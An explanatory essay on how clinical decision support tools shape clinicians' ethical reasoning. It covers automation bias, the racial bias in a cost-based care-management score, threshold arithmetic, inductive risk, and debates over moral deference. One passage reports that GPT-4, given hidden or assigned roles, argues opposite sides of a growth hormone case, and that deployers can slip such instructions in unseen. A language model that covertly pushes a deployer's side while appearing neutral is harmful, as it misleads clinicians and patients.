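# How clinical decision support affects clinicians' ethical reasoning

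## What clinical decision support does, and where ethics enters a clinical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert, ranking or recommendation about a particular patient. This definition follows Nystrom (2020), *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*. The reference to a particular patient excludes software that only writes up a visit or picks a billing code. Hospitals use decision support in diagnosis, prognosis, triage, the choice of treatment and the allocation of scarce resources.

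Clinicians relied on guidelines, scoring systems and protocols long before machine learning. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis of decision support in African health systems, Mussie (2026) accepts that many of the ethical worries are older than AI but argues that AI makes them more serious. Clinicians often cannot inspect the statistical associations behind an output, and the underlying data may represent their patients poorly. One system can also spread the same assumptions to many hospitals at once, and its appearance of scientific objectivity discourages questions.

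### Four kinds of tool

The simplest kind of clinical decision support is the rule-based alert. For example, when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, the software checks the order against the list and shows a warning. Somebody wrote that rule in advance, and a pharmacist who wonders about the warning can look up the rule.

A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to develop a condition. To build one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers use the records of many past patients to fit a statistical model that links earlier measurements (pulse, temperature, blood tests) to whether each patient developed sepsis. The software then applies the model to a new patient and displays a risk, such as 12%. How much a fast pulse adds to that risk is calculated from the records rather than chosen by a developer. In larger machine-learning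 models, so many measurements interact that even a developer may struggle to explain why one patient got 12% and another 6%.

Image readers work in much the same way. Developers train a program on mammograms with known diagnoses, and it marks the areas of a new mammogram that resemble the cancers in that set. Language models, the newest of these tools, are trained on very large quantities of text and answer typed questions in prose. A physician might ask one which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys. She might also ask whether to tell a frightened patient how long he has to live, and get several paragraphs of advice. An alert or a score can address that second question only indirectly, through a warning or a number.

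Nystrom instead sorts the tools by how they change the clinician's job. Some augment a human ability, as when a monitor plots a patient's vital signs as a line, which makes a slow decline easier to see. Others offload work by doing a task and leaving the clinician to check the result. The same program can do either. A risk score augments a doctor's judgment when she compares it with her own estimate, but it offloads work when a hospital lets it select which patients need attention.

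### How many clinicians use them

Estimates of how many physicians use AI depend heavily on what a survey counts. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which reached 1,692 US physicians in January and February, the headline figure of 81% is the share who reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice. It combines the 72% who had brought at least one application into their work with the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Most of the use was borderline decision support or fell outside it. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, and much of the rest was paperwork. Help with diagnosis, which is decision support in the strict sense, rose only from 12% to 17%.

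Language models have spread much faster. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data, and that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. This matters for deference because a surgeon asking about a heart drug has less knowledge of her own to check the answer against. The query logs don't show what clinicians did after asking.

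Other surveys from 2026 vary widely. In November, Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that more than half of the physicians surveyed by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, use AI daily. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, 89% of whom had used AI at work in the past year. Use appears lower outside the United States. In a survey by the publisher Elsevier, 49% of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries used an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Healio's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) covers decision support specifically. In its survey of more than 600 US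 health professionals, 48% of regular AI users said they use AI for that purpose.

These surveys probably undercount the older tools because their questions are about "AI". A physician who clicks through twenty drug warnings a day may honestly answer that she doesn't use it.

### One patient, and the questions a score leaves open

Joan Pruitt, an invented patient, is 68 and has pancreatic cancer that has spread to her liver. Her first course of chemotherapy has stopped working, and her oncologist, who has treated her for a year, has offered a second. The night before her appointment, the hospital's software estimates from her record that she has a 45% chance of dying within six months. This is above the threshold the hospital has set for alerting its doctors, so in the morning the oncologist finds a message beside her name. It recommends a conversation about goals of care, which covers what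 Mrs Pruitt hopes treatment will achieve, what she would put up with to get it, and what she would refuse.

How long she is likely to live is a factual question. Nobody knows the answer yet, but researchers can test the score that estimates it. One patient's death or survival cannot show whether 45% was the right figure, so researchers need to compare the estimate with what happens in a large group. If the score is accurate in this sense, about 45 of every 100 patients who receive that estimate will die within six months. How much time a second course of chemotherapy adds on average, and how many patients it makes seriously ill, are also factual questions.

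How much she values more time is a different sort of question. Suppose the second course offers two extra months on average, but requires a day a week in the clinic and causes nausea on most of the other days. One patient would accept that without hesitation because a grandchild is due. Another would rather have less time and spend it at home. Neither is making a mistake, and no blood test could show which choice is better. Nystrom compares this to a navigation app, which ranks routes by distance and time but ignores whether the driver would enjoy the coast road. Software works on what its makers can express as symbols, and much of what people care about is hard to express that way.

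Another question is who should raise the subject, and with whom. The oncologist knows her best, but a palliative care nurse, who specialises in comfort and quality of life in serious illness, may have more time and more practice. Perhaps her daughter should be in the room. Customs on this differ sharply. Mussie describes earlier interviews in Ethiopia in which older patients and health professionals said that religious commitments and limits on what patients are told about their own illness shaped decisions, and that family involvement could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the practitioner's recommendation. A message that recommends "a conversation with the patient" already leans towards one view of who should be involved.

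Medical ethics has a common vocabulary for such questions. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which first appeared in 1979, as four principles:

- **Autonomy**: respect a patient's right to make her own decisions, with the information she needs to make them.
- **Beneficence**: act for her good.
- **Nonmaleficence**: avoid harming her.
- **Justice**: distribute benefits, burdens and resources fairly.

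The framework does not rank its principles. Each one binds a clinician unless it conflicts with another, and then she has to weigh the two in the case at hand. For Mrs Pruitt they conflict almost at once. Her oncologist might raise the subject today, because a patient can't choose sensibly about chemotherapy without knowing her prognosis (autonomy) and because a toxic drug in the last months of life can do more harm than good (nonmaleficence). A colleague might appeal to the same two principles but wait three weeks, because Mrs Pruitt asked at her last visit to hear no more numbers until after her daughter's wedding. Justice also matters if the palliative care team has room for four new patients this week and the software has flagged eleven.

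Both doctors are doing ethical reasoning, which means noticing that a clinical choice involves competing values, weighing them for this patient, and being able to give the reasons. The four principles are a reasonable way to check whether someone has done that, but they are a poor guide to which of the two doctors is right. Other moral theories also compete with them. Mussie draws on Ubuntu, a family of African moral theories on which a person becomes a person through relationships with others. On that view, the family's place in the conversation looks much more important.

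With the software's reminder, the oncologist does not have to notice for herself that the conversation may be due, which is one part of her reasoning. This could help, because oncologists are busy and the subject is painful, so the conversation is easy to put off. The reminder may prompt her to think about it when she otherwise would not have. But it could also cut her thinking short if she treats the message as just another item to clear.

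### Following advice, and following it without thought

Psychologists who studied pilots and other operators of automated equipment called the second possibility automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over other information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of both errors from aviation and task monitoring, and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task,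 the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Both errors could happen in the oncologist's clinic. Suppose another patient is just as ill as Mrs Pruitt, but his score is low because his recent tests were done at another hospital. If the oncologist says nothing to him because no message appeared, she makes an omission error. Now suppose Mrs Pruitt's own score was high only because of an infection that has since cleared. The oncologist knows this because she treated the infection. If she still relies on the score and tells Mrs Pruitt that she has less time left than they had thought, she makes a commission error.

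Researchers measure these tendencies as rates of overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. If a radiologist reads 100 mammograms with a program that is wrong on 20 of them, and she adopts 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts, her rate of overreliance is 40%. If she rejects 4 of the 80 correct verdicts, her rate of underreliance is 5%. She might have misread some of those 8 mammograms without the program, so a careful experimenter either records her opinion before showing her the program's or adds a comparison without the tool. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used such a comparison, between participants' errors with faulty drug alerts and their errors with no alerts.

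That arithmetic requires a correct answer to compare against, such as a biopsy result showing whether there was a cancer. In the message about Mrs Pruitt, the 45% can be checked, at least over many patients, but there is no such answer for "have the conversation today", on which two conscientious oncologists have just disagreed. A researcher could treat the majority view of an expert panel as correct, but she would then be measuring agreement with the panel, and would count a doctor who departed from it because of the wedding as mistaken. Some choices are plainly wrong, such as keeping a patient in a drug trial by concealing the prognosis she has asked for, and in those cases overreliance means the same thing as it does for mammograms, but most of the hard cases are not of this kind.

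For those, the more useful idea is unexamined deference, which means adopting a recommendation without weighing it, whether or not it is right. One oncologist reads the message, thinks about what Mrs Pruitt said last time, and decides to have the conversation today after all. Another starts the conversation simply because the message recommends it. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so a high rate of agreement with a tool is weak evidence of deference. Experimenters can test whether the advice influences doctors by varying it at random. If doctors who see "talk now" mostly choose to talk and doctors who see "wait" mostly choose to wait, the advice is influencing them. But a doctor may follow the advice because it reminded her of something important, and to distinguish that from deference, a researcher needs to know her reasons as well as her choice.

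### Two claims about the tools

Critics of decision support claim that it makes clinicians defer to it. The World Health Organization holds that humans should stay in "full control" of medical decisions, and hospitals usually meet that demand by leaving final approval to a doctor. Mussie argues that this oversight can become a formality. In this account, practitioners come to follow recommendations they have reason to question, because the output looks objective or the institution endorses it.

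They also claim that the tools hide value judgements. Someone decided that the hospital's software should predict death within six months rather than pain or time spent at home, and someone chose the level of risk at which it sends a message. The oncologist sees a percentage and a recommendation, but not these choices. According to Mussie, AI systems mirror and amplify the values of the people and institutions behind them, and a user could easily mistake those values for fact.

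Either claim could be true without the other. A hospital might publish every choice behind its mortality score and still employ doctors who follow it without thinking, or it might disclose nothing to doctors who ignore the messages. Mrs Pruitt would be worst off if both claims were true, because her care would then be shaped by a judgement about when to talk about dying that nobody who has met her made. How often that happens is an empirical question. Mussie's argument is conceptual, and the interviews behind it covered how families and clinicians in Ethiopia make decisions, not how often clinicians deferred to a machine.

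## How value judgements get into a tool's output

People Mrs Pruitt and her oncologist will never meet made most of the choices behind the message beside her name. Some were technical, such as what to do when a blood test is missing from the record. Others were value-laden assumptions, which depend partly on what someone thinks matters. Such assumptions can enter through the outcome the software predicts, the proxy used for it, the past practice in the training data, the threshold for an alert, the options listed, and the default that applies when nobody intervenes. With language models, they can also enter through the human feedback that shapes the answers and the deploying company's instructions.

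### Outcomes, proxies and old records

If the makers of the hospital's software had chosen to predict severe pain instead of death, different patients would be at the top of the list. A man with crippling arthritis would score high for pain and low for death. Predicting death makes sense if the hospital wants to learn patients' wishes about resuscitation before it is too late. But if it mainly wants to relieve suffering, a list based on risk of death will miss the man with arthritis. The hospital cannot decide which aim should come first by measuring how accurate the software is.

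Records often don't contain what matters, so developers use a proxy, a measurable substitute. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) asked whether alerts much like Mrs Pruitt's could increase goals-of-care discussions at a hospital network in Sherbrooke, Quebec. They measured discussions by code status orders, in which a doctor records whether the patient wants resuscitation. These orders are easy to count, but a doctor can complete one after a hurried question about CPR, without asking what the patient hopes treatment will achieve.

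Past treatment decisions affect a tool's output through its training data. Suppose doctors have usually withdrawn life support early from patients with a certain kind of stroke. Most of those patients died, including some who would have recovered with longer treatment. A model fitted to those records will predict a high risk of death for the next such patient, and his doctors may take that prediction as a reason to withdraw his life support early too.

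Developers also decide how a patient's characteristics should count. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* gives the example of a kidney function equation with an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. Such an adjustment could restrict Black patients' access to kidney transplants.

### A cost score used to find the sick

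The best-known case of a misleading proxy comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year.

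Outside researchers usually see only a commercial tool's output. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its input data and knew what the developers had trained it to predict. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared each patient's score with the patient's later costs, and with the patient's health as recorded in diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

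The score predicted costs about equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the software automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point out that poverty, lack of transport, distrust and doctors' own biases can keep sick people from getting care. If less money is spent on one group at the same level of illness, an accurate forecast of cost will understate that group's need.

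The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

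| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding both expensive and ill patients, and the researchers thought any of the three outcomes could be justified as a measure of who would benefit. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled depending on the outcome chosen. Choosing between the outcomes means deciding what the programme is for. Cost is a natural thing to predict if the programme exists to save money, though avoidable cost looks better even then. For a programme meant to help the sickest, cost is a poor substitute for illness.

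After completing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the two teams replaced future cost with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the software as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the study had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study's figures supported this, but the reply did not address the regulators' objection to using past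 spending to decide who needed care. Senators soon questioned the federal Medicare agency and private insurers as well, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that an ordinary check would not have caught the problem, because a conventional validity test would have found cost to be reliable and well measured. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a "proxy audit" before release, in which developers compare the proxy with clinical records for each group of patients, and argues that this would have exposed the gap. The two claims are compatible, since the audit looks for something the validity test leaves out. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* claims that its method could pick out the least biased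 of the three outcomes using data from only 1,024 patients. However, all these claims were made in hindsight, when it was known which proxy was at fault and which groups to compare, and a developer with a new tool may know neither.

Illness may not be the right target either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a cohort study of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, tested a different rule. Care managers who chose patients by predicted benefit rather than predicted risk saw meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits among those patients. The risk-based rule tended to pick people with long-established conditions and several illnesses, for whom the extra help may do less. A programme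 that adopted the benefit-based rule might therefore prevent more hospital visits while passing over some of its sickest patients. The number of visits prevented does not determine whether that trade-off is just.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Somebody has to choose the level of predicted risk that triggers an alert. That choice depends on how bad it is to miss a patient who needs treatment compared with treating one who doesn't.

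Take a hospital whose doctors start antibiotics when its sepsis software shows an alert. Let *p* be the patient's risk of having sepsis, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not, such as side effects and a small contribution to antibiotic resistance. Treatment brings the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average when

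*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which doctors should treat:

*p\** = *H* / (*B* + *H*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*. If the hospital thinks that treating a real case does 19 times as much good as a needless course of antibiotics does harm, its threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A second hospital worries more about resistance and puts the ratio at about 5.7, which gives a threshold of 15%. The ratio is also the most needless treatments a hospital accepts for each needed one among patients right at the threshold. Of 100 patients at exactly 5% risk, 5 have sepsis and 95 do not, or 19 needless treatments for each needed one. At 15% the numbers are 15 and 85, or about 5.7 for each needed one. Patients above the threshold are more likely to have sepsis, so the proportion of needless treatments among everyone treated is lower.

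Now suppose a patient's predicted risk is 8%. If 100 patients like him were given antibiotics, 92 would get them needlessly and 8 would need them, a ratio of 11.5 to one. That ratio is within the first hospital's limit but beyond the second's, so only the first hospital's doctors see an alert, even though both hospitals run the same model and get the same 8%. The difference comes from how much needless antibiotic use each hospital accepts, but a doctor who worked at both could easily conclude that the software had assessed the patient differently.

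A threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, even if nobody considered it. Developers sometimes choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of real cases the tool flags) and specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag). If the model's predicted risks are accurate, that threshold equals the share of patients who have the condition. A developer who follows this rule where 5% of patients have sepsis therefore treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

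Staff time can also set the threshold. Taseen and Ethier set theirs so that 10% of admissions would trigger an alert, because they reasoned that goals-of-care discussions do minimal harm and that clinicians' time is the real constraint. If a patient turns out to live longer than a year, their calculation counts the time spent as the discussion's only downside. That may be reasonable on average, but it leaves out any distress to someone like Mrs Pruitt, who wants no more numbers before the wedding.

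### Decision curve analysis

The same ratio can help researchers judge whether a tool is worth using. Decision curve analysis, a method for evaluating prediction models, calculates a tool's net benefit:

net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *p\**/(1 − *p\**)

Here *TP* is the number of patients the tool flags correctly, *FP* the number it flags wrongly, and *n* the total number of patients. The fraction *p\**/(1 − *p\**) equals *H*/*B* and sets the weight of a false alarm relative to a correct alert. At a 5% threshold each false alarm cancels one nineteenth of a correct alert, and at 15% it cancels more than a sixth. Researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare the curve with the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody.

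Taseen and Ethier used the method to show that a model can predict well and still be of little use. They compared four models that predict a patient's risk of dying within a year. When a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the models gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 79% to 86% of pairs. But the hospital's doctors had already recorded code status orders in 69% of the relevant stays. With alerts on 10% of admissions, the models would raise that figure by 5.4 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and only two of the four had a higher net benefit than usual care.

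The calculation behind those results assumes that doctors place an order after every alert. For the comparison with usual care, it takes the exchange rate from doctors' existing behaviour, using the ratio of orders for patients who died within the year to orders for patients who did not. This makes current habits the standard of value and gives usual care a net benefit of exactly zero, the same as if doctors recorded no orders at all.

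Allyn, Ferdynus and colleagues (2016), in *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality*, applied the method to a harder decision, whether to move patients from life support to palliative care. They asked whether a score that doctors calculate from 17 measurements, one day after a patient enters intensive care, could help with this decision. Their data covered 4,370 patients at a hospital on the island of Réunion, of whom 23.3% died in the unit. The threshold was the certainty of death above which a patient would choose palliative care, and they presented the method as a way to take account of the wishes of patients or their surrogates.

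Allyn and colleagues calculated the net benefit at many thresholds, without asking any patients what they wanted, and found the score most useful below 50%. Under the formula, a 50% threshold means that the harm of ending life support for someone who would have survived equals the benefit of sparing a dying patient futile treatment. At 30%, the avoidable death counts for less than half as much as that benefit, which few families would accept. A family that thought the avoidable death 19 times worse would need to be 95% certain that the patient would die, and Allyn and colleagues concede that the score is less informative when people demand high certainty. Decision curve analysis is useful here because it makes the disagreement about values explicit, but someone still has to decide which thresholds matter.

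### Options, defaults and instructions

Software that recommends treatments chooses from a list of options, so it cannot recommend one that is missing from the list. A program for Mrs Pruitt's cancer might rank three chemotherapy regimens by expected survival. Each could be a sound recommendation for a patient who wants chemotherapy. But if the list omits stopping chemotherapy and going home with good pain relief, the ranking is based on the assumption that she will continue chemotherapy, and whether to continue is the question she most needs to discuss.

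Defaults determine what happens to patients whom nobody discusses. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the care programme. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to a primary care doctor, who was prompted to consider enrolling them. It did neither for patients below the 55th. A doctor would therefore have had to intervene to keep a patient above the 97th percentile out of the programme, or to get one below the 55th into it. Busy people tend to leave defaults unchanged, so whoever sets the thresholds has a good deal of influence over who is enrolled.

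Value judgements can also enter a language model through the feedback used to train it. After the first stage of training, developers commonly ask people to rate or compare the model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. If the raters like cautious answers, or answers that put the patient's wishes before the family's, the model will tend to give them. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, thinks this feedback raises deeper ethical problems than biased data because it teaches the system whose perspective to put first.

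Kohane describes a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. When a researcher asked GPT-4 to assess the case as a paediatric endocrinologist, it recommended growth hormone. Asked to respond as a health insurer's representative, it gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay. The researcher assigned these roles openly, but a hospital or insurer that deploys a language model can write a similar instruction in text that the clinician never sees. She would then read one side's argument as neutral advice. A single case cannot show how often this happens or which values models favour by default, although researchers have begun to estimate models' value profiles from their answers to many dilemmas.

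### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science discussed a version of this problem long before hospitals had prediction software. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, he said we should demand more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

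The threshold formula makes Rudner's point precise. The software accepts the claim "This patient is at high risk" at a threshold of 5% in one hospital and 15% in the other, and no further data about the patient could show which hospital is right.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. In her example of research on dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. The more borderline slides they call cancerous, the more dangerous the chemical looks. The same difficulty arises when radiologists label mammograms to train an image-reading program. If they mark every doubtful shadow as suspicious, they build their attitude to missed cancers into the program before anybody has chosen a threshold.

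In medicine, the argument has another step, because the patient bears most of the consequences of a mistake. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to decision thresholds that developers build into diagnostic software. Patients differ in how they feel about false positives and false negatives, so a single threshold will suit some of them badly, and clinicians need to find out what each patient values. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a scan with an uncertain finding. Investigating further risks an unnecessary procedure, while leaving it alone risks missing a serious condition.

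Suppose the hospital sends its message at a 40% risk of death, which implies it accepts up to three premature conversations for every two timely ones. For a patient who hates being surprised, *B* is large and the threshold should be lower. Mrs Pruitt wants to get through the wedding first, so for now a premature conversation would do her more harm than the hospital assumed. If she thought it as bad as a timely one would be good, her own threshold would be 50%, and her 45% risk would not trigger a message.

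Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, makes a related argument about treatment recommendations in *Computer knows best?* (2019). She discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, and worries about value judgements that are "fixed and covert". Doctors once decided what was good for patients with little discussion, but medicine has slowly moved towards shared decision making, in which doctor and patient choose together based on the patient's goals. A system that ranks treatments by one fixed goal could bring back the old paternalism, with a computer in the doctor's place. McDougall proposes value-flexible software, which would respond to each patient's goals. She also thinks such software could help shared decision making by prompting doctor and patient to discuss those goals.

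Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, revisit McDougall's exchange with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. Two of Di Nucci's objections are that a system which gives evidence-based advice has not made a decision, and that machine learning could make care more personal because it draws on so much data about different patients. The first is correct, but how much protection it offers depends on whether clinicians treat the advice as advice, which philosophers cannot establish by analysis. The second partly supports McDougall's own proposal, provided that the software learns what the individual patient wants instead of inferring it from similar patients.

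### Could the tool report only a probability?

A natural reply is that software should stick to facts. It should display 8%, without an alert or a recommendation, and leave the decision to the doctor and patient. Richard Jeffrey made the philosophical version of this argument in 1956, in answer to Rudner. He held that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let other people act on them, since the same finding may inform many decisions with different stakes.

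This reply works well for thresholds. A doctor who sees a probability of 8% can apply the patient's own threshold, whereas a fixed alert would hide that there was a threshold to choose. Rudner anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. His objection matters less in a hospital than it might seem, because developers can report a margin of error and anyone can later check the predictions against what happened.

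The reply works much less well for the choice of outcome. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was already close to a pure prediction, and it forecast cost about as accurately for Black patients as for White patients. Removing the 97th-percentile rule would have left doctors with a number that understated how ill their Black patients were. Labelling the score clearly as a forecast of cost would have helped, but doctors would still have lacked the forecast of illness they needed. Some researchers now propose labels that disclose a tool's values more generally.

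Some questions also can't be answered with a probability. When a physician asks a language model whether to tell a patient his prognosis, the answer will contain only some of the relevant considerations, in a particular order. The developer could have the model lay out the case for each side without recommending anything, but would still have to decide which considerations to include.

Even when a bare probability is available, a doctor responsible for twenty inpatients cannot weigh every risk for each of them several times a day, which is why alerts exist. Fixed thresholds are also arguably fairer. If each doctor applied her own, two patients with the same risk and the same wishes could get different care because one doctor feared missed diagnoses more than the other. A hospital can debate a common threshold, publish it and change it. Birch and colleagues' concern suggests a compromise in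 which the hospital sets a starting threshold and the clinician departs from it when the patient's values differ.

That compromise relies on clinicians to make the correction, and the Obermeyer study offers some early evidence on whether they do. Doctors had a say in enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which is generous given that their own test could not distinguish 19.2% from 18.3%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so doctors' deference to the score may not explain all of the gap between 19.2% and 26.9%. The figures also don't show whether the doctors knew that the score predicted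 cost, and a doctor who thought it measured illness would have had little reason to correct it.

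## Arguments for and against deferring to a tool on moral matters

A hospital that sets a starting threshold and trusts its doctors to depart from it assumes that doctors should form their own moral views. Philosophers disagree about whether people should always do so. Some think that a person who adopts a moral verdict without understanding it makes a mistake, even if the verdict is right. Others think that someone who refuses good moral advice risks other people's lives.

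Suppose that a week after her appointment, Mrs Pruitt is unconscious and on a ventilator with a severe infection. Antibiotics may clear the infection but won't treat the cancer. She left no written instructions, and her daughter's wedding is two weeks away. Her doctors and her daughter have to decide whether to continue life support.

Two kinds of software could advise them. The first, a patient preference predictor, estimates what an unconscious patient would choose by comparing her characteristics and circumstances with data on the treatments other people want. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that Mrs Pruitt would refuse further life support. The second kind recommends what to do. METHAD, a "medical ethical advisor", takes in a patient's condition and preferences as numbers, applies a machine-readable version of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, and returns a value from 0 (against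 a treatment) to 1 (in favour). Suppose it returns 0.3 for continuing life support.

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the academic debate about both tools in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* At that time, the preference predictor was only a proposal, and METHAD had run only on hypothetical cases. METHAD's developers had left out the principle of justice, so its score of 0.3 would not reflect whether another patient needed the ventilator.

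The 70% is a claim about what Mrs Pruitt would want, although nobody can now ask her, while the 0.3 is a claim about what her doctors ought to do. Most of the arguments about deference apply much more strongly to the 0.3.

### The case against

The case against deference has four premises:

1. A good moral judgement requires a grasp of the reasons that make it right.
2. A clinician who adopts a tool's verdict without weighing it does not grasp those reasons.
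3. Without them, she cannot answer a patient or relative who asks why.
4. She owes them that answer.

It follows that deference fails the patient even when the verdict is right.

The philosophical literature on moral testimony is mostly about the first premise. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses "pure moral testimony" to mean a moral claim given without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Most people would trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to decide whether to eat them just on the friend's word. Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding, which consists of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow another person's explanation, explain why in her own words, work from the reasons to the conclusion, and work from the conclusion back to the reasons. She can also do the last two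 in similar cases.

A doctor who withdraws life support because of the 0.3 may have none of these abilities. If her next patient has the same infection but no cancer, she won't know whether the verdict still applies. Hills also argues that she would deserve less credit. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

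Each part of this account has critics. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. An experienced intensive care nurse may see that a treatment has gone on too long but struggle to explain why. If Sliwa is right, a clinician's inability to state her reasons is weaker evidence of a defect in her moral understanding than Hills's account suggests.

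Other critics accept that understanding matters but draw a milder conclusion. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), points out that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad, and that nobody gains understanding by ignoring a reliable source. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that people might almost always be right to defer, and holds only that it would have been better to reach the same knowledge unaided. Hills concedes much of this. She thinks a fully virtuous person would rarely defer, but some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

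The argument is also difficult to apply to medicine because understanding and virtue are good for the doctor to have, but Mrs Pruitt needs the right decision. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that a doctor's freedom to decide has no value in itself and deserves protection only as far as it serves the patient better than the alternatives. The same seems true of a doctor's moral understanding. If so, the case against deference in a hospital depends less on the first premise than on the last two, which concern what the doctor owes to other people.

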